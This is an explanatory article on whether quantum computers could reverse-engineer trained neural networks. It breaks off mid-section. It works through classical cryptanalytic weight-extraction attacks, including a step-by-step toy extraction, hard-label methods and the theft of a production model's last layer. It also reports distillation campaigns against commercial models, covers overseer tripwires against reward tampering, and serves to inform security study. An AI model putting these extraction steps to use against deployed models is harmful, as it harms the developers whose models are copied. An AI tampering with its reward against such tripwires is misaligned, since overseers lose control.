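# Can quantum computers attack or reverse-engineer trained neural networks?

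## The claim, and the background needed to judge it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the program does its job. Companies that sell access to a network often keep its weights secret, because anyone who had them could run the network without paying to train it. A quantum computer calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, and for a few problems it needs vastly fewer steps than any published method on an ordinary ("classical") computer. This has led to the worry that a quantum computer could work out a network's secret weights from outside, or attack the network in some other way that classical computers cannot.

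Some security vendors treat this as settled. Gopher Security, which sells protection for AI systems, wrote in June 2026 that "quantum-accelerated differential analysis" transforms model extraction, meaning the recovery of a network's weights, or of a working copy, from its answers to chosen inputs. In the company's account, which appeared as Security Boulevard's *Top 5 Quantum Computing Risks Every AI Security Framework Must Address*, the attacker queries the network, studies the statistical variation in its output and reconstructs the weights "with surgical precision". The quantum attack in the accompanying diagram carries the label "Exponentially faster inversion of weights/data". (Inversion usually means getting training examples back out of a trained network.)

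Kirkwood (2025), the chief information security officer of Exabeam, another vendor, makes much the same case in *Quantum Threats to Machine Learning*. Kirkwood expects that copying a model, which now takes weeks, "could run in hours or even minutes", and that attackers could produce adversarial inputs (inputs changed slightly so that the network gets them wrong) exponentially faster because they could run every test in parallel.

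Neither vendor names an algorithm that extracts weights, and neither cites an experiment. Gopher Security mentions "Shor's or Grover's-like algorithmic speedups", but only for training-data inversion, and doesn't explain how either algorithm would apply. Kirkwood mentions Shor's algorithm only for breaking encryption, its established use. For the general threat, Gopher Security relies on one industry analysis, apparently The Quantum Insider's *From Quantum Threat to AI Exposure* (2026), which is a promotional piece for a company named 01Quantum. It lists extraction and inversion as risks of deploying AI in general and does not claim that quantum computers speed them up.

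The commercial interest behind these posts does not make their claims false, but the posts offer nothing to check and conflate separate issues. Breaking the encryption on a file of weights is a different attack from deducing the weights from a network's answers, and only the first has a famous quantum algorithm behind it. "Differential" extraction of weights is a real but classical method, which *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (Schneier, 2024) brought to a wider audience. Some research that seems to support the claims concerns a different target. *QuantumLeak* (Fu, Yang and Chu, 2024) describes how to steal quantum neural networks, which are trainable quantum circuits and not the networks in commercial use.

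### Weights and units

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant (the constant counts as a weight too) and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a ReLU network the function is max(0, z), so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Here is a complete ReLU network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units:

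h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

The network has eight weights: 2, −1 and 1 for the first unit, 1, 1 and −3 for the second, and 3 and −2 for the output. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so y = 6. The input (2, 2) gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, so y = 7. Training would start with arbitrary weights and adjust them repeatedly until y was close to the right answer on a large set of examples. Large language models do similar arithmetic with billions of weights, although not all their components are ReLU units.

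Now suppose that someone can see only inputs and outputs, and feeds in (t, t) for increasing values of t. From t = −1 to t = 1.5, the output rises by 3 whenever t increases by 1. Beyond 1.5, it falls by 1 for the same increase, because the second unit has switched on. The graph of the network over the whole plane is a set of flat pieces that meet in creases, and the position of each crease depends on the weights of one unit. So someone can learn about the weights from the outputs without using quantum mechanics.

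The outputs don't fully determine the weights. Doubling the first unit's weights to 4, −2 and 2 and halving its output weight to 1.5 leaves y the same for every input. Swapping the two units, together with their output weights, also leaves y unchanged. No query attack can distinguish these versions on any computer, so "recovering the weights" always means recovering them up to changes of this sort.

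### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit's state is a combination of both, called a superposition. The state is described by two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Reading the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. A register of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but reading it gives only one string and destroys the superposition.

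Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative and cancel. The standard small example is the Hadamard gate, which turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and 1 into one with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. Applying the gate once to 0 and then reading the result gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice before reading always gives 0, because the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are ½ and −½, which cancel, while the contributions to the amplitude of 0 add up to 1. All quantum algorithms depend on this kind of interference to cancel wrong answers and reinforce right ones, and the designer has to arrange it without knowing which answers are right.

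A quantum computer can't find a network's weights just by testing every possible setting in parallel. Suppose each of the eight weights above is an 8-bit number, so that there are 2⁶⁴ possible settings. A quantum computer could hold all of them in superposition and compare each with a record of the network's answers in one pass. But reading the register would then return a single setting at random, with about one chance in 18 billion billion of being the one an attacker wants. Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, has objected to the "all answers at once" picture for many years. In his Quanta Magazine essay *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, he points out that anyone content with a random answer could have picked one without a quantum computer.

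A less familiar example shows how much the single readout limits a quantum computer. Suppose a function f sends exactly two inputs to each output, and the task is to find two inputs that share one. As Aaronson (2022) explains in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, querying f once on a superposition of all inputs and then reading only the output register leaves an equal superposition of two inputs x and y with f(x) = f(y). The state now contains the answer, but reading it gives x or y and destroys the other. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state first, and a fresh run will almost certainly produce a different pair. If one state could be read twice, the problem would be trivial. Instead, the best quantum algorithm needs about N^(1/3) queries for N inputs, a modest improvement on the roughly √N that a classical algorithm needs.

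Quantum computers are still limited by stray interactions with the environment, which act like premature readings. The known remedy, error correction, uses dozens or thousands of physical qubits for each qubit of the calculation. Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, considers it beyond serious dispute that quantum computers now beat classical ones at certain special tasks, but writes that "Scalable fault-tolerance is still in the future". The algorithms below need fault tolerance to run at any size that matters for an attack.

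### What "efficient" means

Asking how many times faster a quantum computer is than a classical one has no general answer, since the advantage lies in how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time is polynomial: it grows no faster than n^c for some fixed c. For n = 100, a running time of n³ is a million steps. A quasi-polynomial time of n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, and an exponential time of 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. (For a network, n might be the number of inputs, units or weights, and it pays to check which one a theorem uses.)

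P is the class of problems that a classical computer can solve efficiently, and BQP is the class that a quantum computer can solve efficiently with a small chance of error. A claim of quantum advantage in this sense requires showing that a problem is in BQP and that it is not in P. Aaronson insists on treating these requirements separately, and the vendors address neither. Many proposals have failed the second. In 2018, Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that was only polynomially slower than a well-known quantum machine-learning algorithm for the same task, and later work did the same for many others. A quantum algorithm for extracting a network's weights is therefore weak evidence of quantum advantage until someone has looked hard for a classical algorithm with the same access to the network.

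We can measure an algorithm's work by counting its elementary operations, which is what matters in practice, or by counting only its queries to a black box whose internals it cannot inspect. Theorists can often prove tight lower bounds on queries but almost never on operations, so most firm statements about what quantum computers cannot do concern queries.

### Grover's search and Shor's periods

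Grover's algorithm finds a marked item among N with about √N checks, while a classical search needs on the order of N. Each round runs the check, which flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, and then reflects every amplitude about their average. With N = 4, one round is enough. All four amplitudes start at ½. The check turns the marked one into −½, which lowers the average to ¼. Reflection then takes each unmarked amplitude from ½ to 0 and the marked one from −½ to 1, so measurement is certain to find the marked item. For large N, each round adds only a little to the marked amplitude (roughly 2/√N at the start), and the search takes about 0.79√N rounds.

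Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1994, before Grover had found his algorithm, that no quantum computer can search an unstructured list with substantially fewer queries than the square root allows. Grover's algorithm would cut the toy network's 2⁶⁴ guesses to around 2³², a real saving, but a network with a thousand 8-bit weights would still need about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ guesses instead of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, which is far too many to try. Even where a square-root speedup would help in theory, Aaronson expects the overhead of error correction to cancel it out for a very long time, possibly forever.

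Most of the excitement comes from Shor's algorithm. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* showed how to factor a whole number in a number of steps polynomial in its number of digits, and how to solve the related discrete logarithm problem equally fast. The security of RSA and elliptic-curve encryption rests on the difficulty of these two problems. No published classical algorithm comes close to this speed. The qualifier "published" is necessary because Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI on 5 December that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without disclosing which cryptography or how they found them.

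Factoring a number can be turned into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, which leaves remainder 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, and each shares a factor with 15, which gives 15 = 3 × 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by stepping through the sequence. A quantum computer puts many exponents into superposition, computes all the remainders and applies a Fourier transform, an operation that picks out frequencies. Contributions that do not fit the period cancel. Measuring the result gives a number from which a short classical calculation recovers the period, usually after a few runs.

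All of this depends on the sequence being periodic. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) makes that promise part of the definition of the problem, and says quantum algorithms succeed in number-theoretic cryptography because number theory is rich in such patterns. Without that promise, the quantum advantage shrinks. For any yes-or-no question about a black box that has an answer for every possible box, the quantum and classical query counts differ by at most a fourth power. For some questions, such as whether the number of ones in a string is odd, a quantum computer offers no real improvement.

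Researchers don't yet fully know how far this need for structure extends. The long-standing conjecture is that a classical algorithm can imitate any quantum query algorithm, on most inputs, with only polynomially more queries. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, proved it for algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of parallel rounds. They showed that t^O(d²) classical queries are enough to imitate t quantum queries made in d rounds, so a counterexample would have to use many rounds, each building on the last. The conjecture doesn't rule out larger speedups on problems where the answer is one of many valid solutions instead of a yes or no. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum advantage for such a problem, using a completely random function.

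These theorems do not prove that weights are safe, because "most inputs" means most of all conceivable black boxes, and trained networks are a tiny, atypical fraction of those. An exponential gain would have to come from some regularity in the network that interference can exploit, such as periodicity. The creases of an ordinary ReLU network form no obvious periodic pattern, though a designer can build a network that computes a periodic function.

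### What the attacker can get at

Whether an attack is possible at all depends on what the attacker has to work with. There are six cases worth keeping apart.

- Random labelled examples: inputs arrive at random from some distribution, each with the network's answer, and the attacker has no say in which.
- Classical queries: the attacker picks an ordinary input and receives an ordinary answer. Learning theorists use the term "membership query" when the answer is a yes or no. A customer of an online model has roughly this, though the service may round or shorten its answers.
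- Quantum example states: the attacker receives a state ∑ √D(x) |x, c(x)⟩, which holds every input x with its label c(x) at once, weighted by its probability D(x). Reading it straight away gives one random labelled example and nothing more.
- Superposition queries: the attacker prepares a superposition of inputs of their own choosing and passes it through the network without any measurement on the way.
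- The weights in the clear, as with any model that its developer has published. Nothing remains to extract, but the attacker may still want adversarial inputs or traces of the training data.
- An encrypted file of weights. The obstacle here is the encryption, and the network inside could as well be a photograph.

*Improved Bounds on Quantum Learning Algorithms* formally defines random examples, membership queries, and quantum versions of both. Whether a quantum learner has an advantage can depend on which of these are available. For example, when all inputs are equally likely, a classical learner with membership queries can identify DNF formulas, such as "(a and b) or (c and not d)", in polynomial time. Whether it could do so from random examples alone was a longstanding open problem when *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) appeared, but Nader Bshouty and Jeffrey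 Jackson had already shown that quantum examples are enough. However, the main theorem of the 2016 paper shows that a learner that must handle every possible distribution needs as many quantum examples as classical ones, up to a constant factor. A speedup under one kind of access and one distribution is therefore weak evidence of a speedup under others.

The six are also not equally realistic. An ordinary server stores an incoming request as definite bits, which amounts to measuring it, so any superposition is gone before the request reaches the network. An attacker can therefore make only classical queries to an ordinary online model, however good their quantum computer is. The quantum computer can help only with the calculation on the answers afterwards.

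### An early assessment

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, looked at quantum computing some years before the vendors did. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, asked whether people in that field needed to understand quantum computing and concluded that they mostly did not. They described the paper as exploratory, and it does not cover the theft of weights, but it reduces the subject to three rules of thumb that also apply to attackers.

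The rule they call quantum speedup is that a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and usually only quadratically faster. Quantum obfuscation means nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it runs, because reading the state disturbs it and copying it is impossible. Quantum isolation means a quantum computer cannot interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition, which is why an ordinary server cannot take a superposition query.

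They argued from the speedup rule that quantum computing produces "compute overhang" and little "insight overhang", meaning that it makes known methods practical to run but doesn't supply new ideas about what the problem is. They thought alignment had too few good formal statements of its problems, and they knew of no case in which quantum computing had provided one. Researchers could therefore treat a quantum computer as a black box that speeds up computation.

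That seems reasonable for alignment in 2019, but it applies less well to security, for two reasons. First, model extraction is already formally stated (given a function, find its weights), which makes it the kind of problem where they say quantum computing might help. Second, they set aside the exponential case because a design that is safe only as long as the agent lacks exponentially more computing power isn't really safe. But cryptography relies on attackers lacking that much power, and so does any hope of keeping a network's weights secret from someone who can see its answers. The picture of a general accelerator also slightly overstates what a quantum computer can do. Grover's algorithm more or less fits that picture, but Shor's is a new method that helps with only some problems.

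Sevilla and Moreno allow four possible exceptions, all in supervising an AI system while it runs. A tripwire, a mechanism that detects an agent tampering with its own reward, might fail if it has to read the agent's internal state and part of that state is quantum. Adversarial blinding, which hides from an agent how its reward is produced, might work better if the overseer has a quantum computer and the agent does not. The same imbalance could help an overseer check work that the agent could not check for itself. The fourth exception is detecting side effects. Interacting with the outside world would partly collapse a quantum agent's state, but they find no efficient way to detect this, since checking for a collapse causes one. In all four cases, the agent or its overseer has the quantum computer, and none involves an outsider trying to obtain the weights of an ordinary network. If anything,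 the obfuscation rule favours the defender, because a network running on quantum hardware would be harder to inspect than one on ordinary chips.

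## How ordinary computers already recover weights from a network's answers

Researchers can already recover a network's weights by querying it with ordinary computers, so a quantum attack only matters if it does better. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that the outputs of a network with smooth "sigmoid" units determine its weights, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the units, but his proof gave no practical way to find them. Practical methods came later, mostly for ReLU networks, where researchers can use abrupt changes in the output's slope to identify the units one at a time.

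### A worked example

The two-unit network from the previous section will do as a target:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose the attacker knows that the network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output, y, but doesn't know any of the weights. They can send any input and read y exactly.

The attacker starts by looking for creases. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) give 3, 6, 7 and 6. On the line of inputs (t, t), the first two answers fit 3 + 3t and the last two fit 9 − t. These lines cross at t = 1.5, where both equal 7.5. The attacker sends (1.5, 1.5), gets 7.5, and concludes that a single crease separates the two pieces. Any other answer would mean several creases, and the attacker would search smaller intervals. The inputs (−3, −3) and (−2, −2) both give 0, and that flat stretch meets 3 + 3t at t = −1, which is the second crease.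 At each crease, some unit's sum is exactly zero. Cryptographers call such an input a critical point, and the attacker now has one for each unit.

Next they step off each crease to either side and measure how fast y changes with x₁ and with x₂.

| Where the attacker measures | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, −1), one side of the first crease | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −1), the other side | 6 | −3 |
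| Difference | 6 | −3 |
| (1, 1.5), one side of the second crease | 6 | −3 |
| (2, 1.5), the other side | 4 | −5 |
| Difference | −2 | −2 |

Only one unit switches on or off at a crease. Every other unit contributes the same slope on both sides, so subtracting the slopes on one side from those on the other leaves only the switching unit's weights multiplied by its output weight. The first difference is 6 to −3, so the first unit's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The second unit's are in the ratio 1 to 1. Each unit's sum, including its constant, is zero at its critical point, which determines the constant. For the second unit, x₁ + x₂ is 3 at (1.5, 1.5), so the constant must be −3.

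The attacker still doesn't know each unit's sign, because x₁ + x₂ − 3 and −x₁ − x₂ + 3 are zero on the same line and so make the same crease. To find out which side turns the second unit on, they can move across its crease in a direction that keeps the first unit's sum constant, such as one step in x₁ for every two in x₂. The answer is still 7.5 at (1.4, 1.3) but falls to 6.9 at (1.6, 1.7), so the unit is on when x₁ + x₂ is above 3, and its sum is x₁ + x₂ − 3. The answer fell by 0.6 as that sum rose from 0 to 0.3, so the unit's output weight is −2. The same test on the first unit gives an output weight of 3. The attacker has now recovered the whole network with about two dozen queries, up to the rescaling that no query can detect.

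A real image network may have 3,072 inputs instead of two, so measuring the slopes at a single point takes about 3,000 queries. Superposition queries might speed up this step. The attacker's freedom to choose inputs matters a great deal. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1993 that, for a fixed collection of labelled examples, deciding whether some three-unit network fits them is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

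### Several layers

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this procedure to deeper networks by treating weight recovery as codebreaking. Like a neural network, a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size chunks, alternates linear steps that contain secret numbers with non-linear steps that everyone knows. Cryptanalysts attack such ciphers by encrypting pairs of chosen inputs that differ slightly. Nobody designs neural networks to withstand this kind of attack, whereas cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand it.

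Their attack recovers one layer at a time. An attacker who has the first layer's weights can compute that layer's outputs and treat them as the inputs of a smaller network. But creases from all layers appear together, and the attacker can't tell in advance which layer each one came from. The attacker therefore runs the first-layer calculation on every critical point they find. Two critical points of the same first-layer unit give the same weights up to scale, while those of deeper units give results that don't match each other, so the attacker keeps the results that repeat.

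In deeper layers, the attacker can't change one hidden value at a time, so they have to solve a system of linear equations. On average, half the units in the previous layer are off at any given input, and the attacker can't learn the weight on a connection from a unit that is off. Each critical point therefore gives only part of a weight vector, and the attacker merges parts that agree where they overlap.

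Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed about three million queries and less than an hour to copy a network with 100,480 weights that recognises handwritten digits. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That network had only one hidden layer, and the deepest one they extracted had three hidden layers and 1,110 weights. The obstacle was finding the signs. In most deep layers the attacker can't hold the other units fixed as in the worked example, so the only general method left was to try every combination of signs in a layer, which takes 2ⁿ attempts for n units.

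*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed that search. In its main technique, the "neuron wiggle", the attacker starts at a critical point and nudges the input in the direction that changes the chosen unit's sum the most, then in the opposite direction. The unit passes on only one of these changes, so the output usually moves more on the side where the unit is on. Since other units add noise, the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and uses the overall result to choose the sign. For the first two layers and the last one, the attacker finds the signs by solving systems of equations.

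They tested this on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network had eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1,249,802 weights. Trying all the signs would have meant 2²⁵⁶ combinations per layer, but the new techniques took about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. Grover's algorithm would have reduced each layer's search to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, still far too many to run, so the better classical method helped far more here than a quantum computer would have.

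The 30 minutes was the time to recover only the signs. The experiment took everything else about the weights as given, and at that point nobody could have supplied the rest. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that earlier attacks got stuck after the third hidden layer, with one exception, which they attribute to an unusually easy fourth layer. On a network with 16 units per layer, the best earlier implementation had found 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer when they stopped it after 36 hours.

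They traced this to two faults in the 2020 method. In deep layers, the equations often contain too little independent information, and the method then returns wrong weights without warning. It can also mistake a critical point from a deeper layer for one in the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues corrected both faults and combined two of the sign techniques. They describe the result as the first complete extraction in polynomial time from queries alone.

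The networks were tiny. The larger of the two that the attack recovered had eight hidden layers of eight units each, and recovering it took nearly a billion queries and about 20 hours on a desktop processor. The attack found 99.9 per cent of the weights that affect the output, but almost all of the network's 25,000 or so weights are in the first layer, which is easy to recover. In later layers, it missed up to a tenth of them. As a result, the copy was accurate (to within 0.04 per cent) on only about 73 per cent of the input space. On a network with 16 units per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 units, and those too imprecisely to determine their signs.

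More queries would not recover every weight. If one unit feeds another but is off at all of the second unit's critical points, the attacker cannot measure the weight between them, even though that weight affects the output for other inputs. In a test on one network, doubling the number of critical points raised the share of the input space where the attacker had every relevant weight from 74.1 to 74.8 per cent.

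For ordinary ReLU networks with exact outputs, the known attacks take polynomial time, so a quantum computer could offer at most a polynomial speedup. This limit is not guaranteed for every network, because the classical attacks are heuristics that can fail on some networks, and theorists can construct networks that are provably hard to learn.

### When the attacker sees only a label

Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "car", without scores. The attacker then can't measure slopes, because a small enough change to the input almost never changes the label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack for this case, which took exponential time and handled networks with at most four hidden units.

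Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found that an attacker who sees only labels can recover the weights from the shape of the boundary between them. Suppose the two-unit network above only reveals whether y is more than 6. Where only the first unit is on, the boundary between yes and no is the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. Where both are on, it is 4x₁ − 5x₂ = −3. The two lines meet at (4/3, 5/3), which lies on the second unit's crease. An attacker can follow the boundary by asking for labels on either side of it, and a bend in the boundary means a unit has switched.

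They call such a bend a dual point. In this toy network, one dual point gives a single point on the crease. In a network with thousands of inputs, it gives all but one of the crease's dimensions, because the two flat pieces of boundary meet along them. A second dual point from the same unit supplies the missing dimension. To find that unit's sign, the attacker moves along the boundary from a dual point in both directions and measures the distance before a unit in a later layer switches. The distance is usually shorter on the side where the earlier unit is on. The effect can be weak, and if only 55 per cent of trials favour one sign, the attacker needs about a thousand trials for 99 per cent confidence.

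The network in their experiment had 935,370 weights and 832 units in four hidden layers. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and the signs took an estimated 8.5 hours more. But the researchers had help that a real attacker would lack. They computed slopes from the network's own formulas instead of estimating them from labels, and assumed at each layer that they had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They also did not count the time needed to work out which dual points belong to the same unit. They say a complete black-box version has yet to be built.

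In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated that the omitted step, sorting the dual points by the 2024 method, would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer of a network with the same design. Their own method, which computes a rough weight vector from each dual point and checks whether pairs of these vectors are nearly parallel, took 6.4 hours on that layer. However, they used the network's actual weights to find the dual points.

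Without such help, Chen and colleagues recovered the first two layers of a much smaller network, up to sign, and 26 of the 64 units in its third. They also extracted the convolutional part of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s that anyone can train on a laptop. (Convolutional layers apply the same few weights all over an image.) The extraction took under 13 hours and about two billion queries, which would cost around $200,000 at a hundredth of a cent each.

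*Normal Alignment* (2026) reports that the 2024 method for finding signs does only slightly better than guessing in deeper layers and sometimes assigns the wrong sign with high confidence. To correct its errors on two small test networks, an attacker would have had to try 2⁵² combinations for one and 2⁸² for the other. Grover's algorithm would cut these searches to about 2²⁶ and 2⁴¹ rounds, so a quantum speedup would at least be worth discussing here. But *Normal Alignment* recovers all the signs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer by comparing the directions of neighbouring pieces of boundary.

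Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, question the claim that label-only extraction takes polynomial time. One difficulty is that a unit that is on for almost every input makes almost no creases, which they address by combining information across layers. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction*, have since described a full label-only attack on convolutional networks. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats a defence based on training the network differently.

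### Transformers and rounded numbers

Large language models are transformers, which alternate "attention" layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, with feed-forward layers much like those above. Many transformers use smooth units called GELU and SiLU, whose output bends gradually, so there are no creases to find. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote that the only assumption their attack could not do without was that the network's units are piecewise linear.

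*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) gets around this by measuring curvature. A unit that contributes a·g(w·x + b) to the output, where g is the smooth function, contributes a·g″(w·x + b) times wwᵀ to the matrix of second derivatives. The matrix wwᵀ depends only on the unit's weights, so it stays the same for every input while the number in front of it changes. Measurements at many inputs therefore give different weighted sums of the same matrices, one for each unit, and under suitable conditions the attacker can separate them. The attacker then holds the recovered directions fixed and fits the remaining weights with further queries.

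Researchers have also studied how to recover attention weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves results for a simplified setting and states that they have no immediate practical implications. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (November 2026) attacks one complete block, with attention, normalisation and a feed-forward layer, assuming the attacker knows the architecture and gets numerical outputs. A commercial language model stacks dozens of such blocks, and its customers can only send text made from a fixed list of tokens (words and pieces of words), so they can't change an input by a millionth to measure a slope. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed this restriction as an open problem in 2023, and the single-block attack doesn't solve it for a whole model.

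The words "arbitrary precision" in that title point to another obstacle, which is error in the network's answers. If each answer may be off by as much as η, a slope estimated from two inputs a distance ε apart may be off by as much as 2η/ε. Moving the inputs further apart reduces this error, but only until another crease falls between them, and creases are closely spaced in big networks. The attacks on exact outputs assume 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are around one part in 10¹⁶. Many commercial models use 16-bit or shorter numbers, with errors of about one part in a thousand or worse.

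Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. In the 2020 experiments, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to ruin the recovery of the third until the researchers added a step to refine the weights. The paper on the single-block attack leaves models that run natively at low precision to future work. A quantum computer would not obviously help, because if it worked from the same rounded answers, it would lack the same digits.

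### One layer of a commercial language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted exact information from commercial models by attacking only the last layer. That layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of scores. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of W's h columns. If h were 2, the scores for any third prompt would generally be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two, however large the vocabulary. An attacker who collects more than h lists can count how many are linearly independent, which gives h, and can work out W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

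Services showed customers only the highest few scores, but some also let them raise the score of any token they chose, so an attacker could see every token's score by raising each one in turn. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and learned that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

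### Copying a model without its weights

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities and has little use for its exact weights. The normal way to copy abilities is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The copy can differ in design and size, and its weights needn't resemble the original's. Distillation works on text and rounded outputs, so none of the obstacles above apply. Developers also use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

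In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without authorisation, through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and put one campaign by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

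The US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. These figures and judgements come from the companies making the accusations and their government. It is much harder to tell how much distillation improved the resulting models, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats as the central question about the February accusations.

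The most valuable material is a model's reasoning, the working it produces before its final answer, which developers now often hide. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had been extracting hidden reasoning from the company's models since early July. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating the models' interactions, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

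Defences against this kind of copying limit access and detect copiers. The three US agencies recommend watching for accounts that jump straight to maximum usage, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning.

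## What superposition queries would add

If a network accepted superpositions, a quantum computer would need very few queries to measure its slopes at a point, while a classical attacker needs thousands for an image network. For a function f with one-bit answers, a superposition query is an operation that takes |x, b⟩ to |x, b ⊕ f(x)⟩. It leaves the input x unchanged and flips the answer bit b only if f(x) is 1. If the attacker supplies a superposition of many x, the operation acts on every term.

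### A hidden string in one query

Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani published the simplest useful example in 1993. A black box holds a secret string a of n bits. Given an input x, it outputs 1 if x has an odd number of ones in the positions where a has a 1, and 0 otherwise. A classical attacker learns at most one bit from each query and so needs n of them, while Bernstein and Vazirani's quantum algorithm needs only one.

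The attacker first puts the answer qubit into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Flipping this qubit swaps the two amplitudes, which is the same as multiplying both by −1. The query therefore leaves the answer qubit unchanged and multiplies the amplitude of every x whose answer is 1 by −1, an effect called phase kickback.

Suppose n = 2 and the secret is 11. The attacker starts with amplitude ½ on each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the amplitudes become ½, −½, −½ and ½. The attacker then applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit, which in effect compares this pattern of signs with the pattern each possible secret would produce. For 11 the patterns match, and four contributions of ¼ add to 1. For each of the other three strings, two contributions are positive and two are negative, so they cancel. Measuring the qubits therefore gives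 11 with certainty, and the same cancellation happens for any n.

### Thousands of slopes in one query

The secret string is a list of weights that are each 0 or 1, and the answer is the last binary digit of a weighted sum. Jordan's *Fast quantum algorithm for numerical gradient estimation* extended the method to functions of real numbers, where the unknown list is the gradient, which is the function's slope in each of its d inputs. An amplitude is a complex number, so a query can turn its angle, or phase, by any amount instead of only flipping its sign. Jordan's algorithm turns each amplitude by an angle proportional to the function's value.

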